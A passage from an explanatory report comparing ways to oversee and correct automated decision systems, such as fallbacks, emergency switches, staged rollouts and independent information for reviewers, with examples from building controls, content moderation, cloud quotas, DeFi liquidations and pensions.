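| Who could stop it | operators and local controls | Meta, or the Board for single posts | Google's engineers | Congress |
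| When a mistake showed | minutes | when a person reviewed the post | seconds | about two years |
| What a correction left behind | little | lost audience | lost sales | unequal pensions |

Switching to a fallback worked best where the old method was still in working order. In the building trials, Trane's rules ran the plant every other day, so everyone knew they worked. An institution that retires its old procedure loses this protection, because its staff get out of practice and the old settings may no longer suit the people who depend on them.

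An emergency switch is useful when harm builds up more slowly than people can act. Google's switch took 40 minutes and still prevented many more hours of failed requests. At Aave, the wrongful liquidations were over within two minutes, so the same switch would not have prevented any of them. Only checks before the change or a staged rollout can protect against harm that fast.

Staged rollout works if a mistake shows up before the next stage begins and affects only the part of the system that received the change. In a pension scheme, though, each stage might have to last for years, and the stages would give different groups different benefits. Calculations under unusual conditions are a better test for pensions, and they matter even more for a learned policy, because nobody can read its formula and notice an error such as counting inflation twice.

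Human reviewers need a source of information other than the system they are reviewing. The Al-Shifa appeal never reached a person, and the UK data centre's staff could not bypass a controller that had a false reading. Automation bias is another reason to give reviewers an independent source.

A badly set liquidation threshold can cause harm within minutes, as in the quota outage, and rolling it back does not reverse the losses, as in the pension case. Deposit caps are more like cooling setpoints, so a policy's good record with them is little reason to let it set liquidation thresholds too.
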